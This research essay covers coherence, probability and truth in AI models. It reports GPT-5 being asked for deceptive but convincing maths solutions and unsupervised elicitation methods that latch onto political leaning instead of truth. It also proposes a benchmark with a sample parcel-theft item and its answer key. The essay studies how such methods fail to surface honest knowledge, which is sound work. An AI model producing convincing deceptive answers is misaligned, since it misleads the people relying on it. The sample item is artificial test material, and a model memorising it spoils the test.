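In a small experiment, the researchers asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard maths problems and for deceptive ones that were "incorrect but convincing". A tiny model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. The researchers also used the model to measure how much more probable several solutions were together than they would be if unrelated, which is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of coherence. Honest solutions scored higher on this measure, presumably because correct methods resemble each other more than made-up ones do.

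In another experiment, a model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems in light of its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 46%, but identifying that round required knowing the correct answers. Without a safeguard that drew half of the new answers from the original model, some runs converged on a narrow set of answers that were consistent with one another but often wrong.

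### When the most natural pattern is not the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of such methods under harder conditions. They left out internal coherence maximization but included a related method that uses less compute and labels about as accurately. More prominent distractions did more harm. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered their accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

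The result was starker for political comments. When the researchers asked whether each comment was factually correct, nearly every method sorted the comments by political leaning instead. The methods also scored political opinions almost as decisively as maths answers, although the opinions had no correct label. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed grouping similar activity patterns before looking for truth, because the most prominent feature may not be knowledge. This remedy did not change the overall result.

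A few outside labels sometimes helped. One probe was trained only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. In the bigger of two models, it ranked a safe computer command above a malicious one 87% of the time. No other method exceeded 75% when nearly all the training examples were safe. But the probe reached only 67% in the smaller model, and combining it with the other methods was also unreliable.

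Canavan and colleagues used Llama models from 2024 with no chain of thought, so current models may do better. But they also point out that, with any model, developers would use these methods where nobody has the answers, so a method that had found the wrong pattern could keep producing consistent labels without anyone noticing.

### A proposed test

None of these experiments changed how good a story was while keeping the evidence the same. The proposed test below would do so.

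Each item has four versions, which combine a well-connected or disconnected account with a high or low probability. In the sample item, a parcel has vanished from a porch, and the model must say whether theft is more likely than not. Every version contains the same facts. Each also states how many of 200 earlier parcels that vanished in the same circumstances had been stolen.

| Account | 150 of the 200 were stolen | 50 of the 200 were stolen |
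|---|---|---|
| **Connected:** At noon the courier left a parcel on the porch. The label bore a watchmaker's name, so anyone could guess that it was valuable. At one, a stranger stopped at the gate and looked at the porch. By two the parcel had gone. | Yes (0.75) | No (0.25) |
| **Disconnected:** The parcel had gone by two. A stranger stopped at the gate at one and looked at the porch. The label bore a watchmaker's name. The courier had left the parcel on the porch at noon. | Yes (0.75) | No (0.25) |

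The connected account puts the events in order and states a motive that any reader could infer from the label. It adds no evidence, so a model should give the same answer in both rows. The disconnected account works like the witness order in Pennington and Hastie's experiment. Before the test, people who hadn't seen the figures would rate the accounts to confirm that the connected one makes a better story.

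The scoring would separate false acceptance (saying yes when the probability is low) from false rejection (saying no when it is high). Suppose that when the accounts are connected, a model wrongly accepts 40% of the improbable claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the probable ones. When they are disconnected, the figures are 15% and 35%. Its accuracy is 75% in both cases, so a single score would show no effect. The separate rates show that connected accounts make the model say yes 25 percentage points more often, for probable and improbable claims alike. Asking the model for a probability as well would reveal smaller shifts.

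To keep models from relying on memory, a program would change the names, settings, numbers and sentence order in every item, and people would check that the facts still matched the original. The test would need several hundred different items rather than a few repeated many times. A good story would be probable in about half the items, so a model that had learned to distrust every vivid account would fail, as would one that trusted them all.

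The sample item may be too easy for recent models, because the figure they need is in the text. Harder versions could place the figure pages earlier in a long file or make the model search for it. Developers could then run the test before and after each kind of training. A model that had learned to weigh flight choices correctly, for example, might still be misled by the story of the watchmaker's parcel.

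The design has one serious gap because a model could get a perfect score by reading only the figures and ignoring the accounts, even though an account's coherence is often real evidence. A companion set of items would therefore leave out the figures and vary where the account came from. In one version, two neighbours who have never spoken to each other both describe a red van at the gate. In another, the second neighbour repeats what the first one said. The two versions would be equally coherent, but only the first should make the model much more confident that there was a van.
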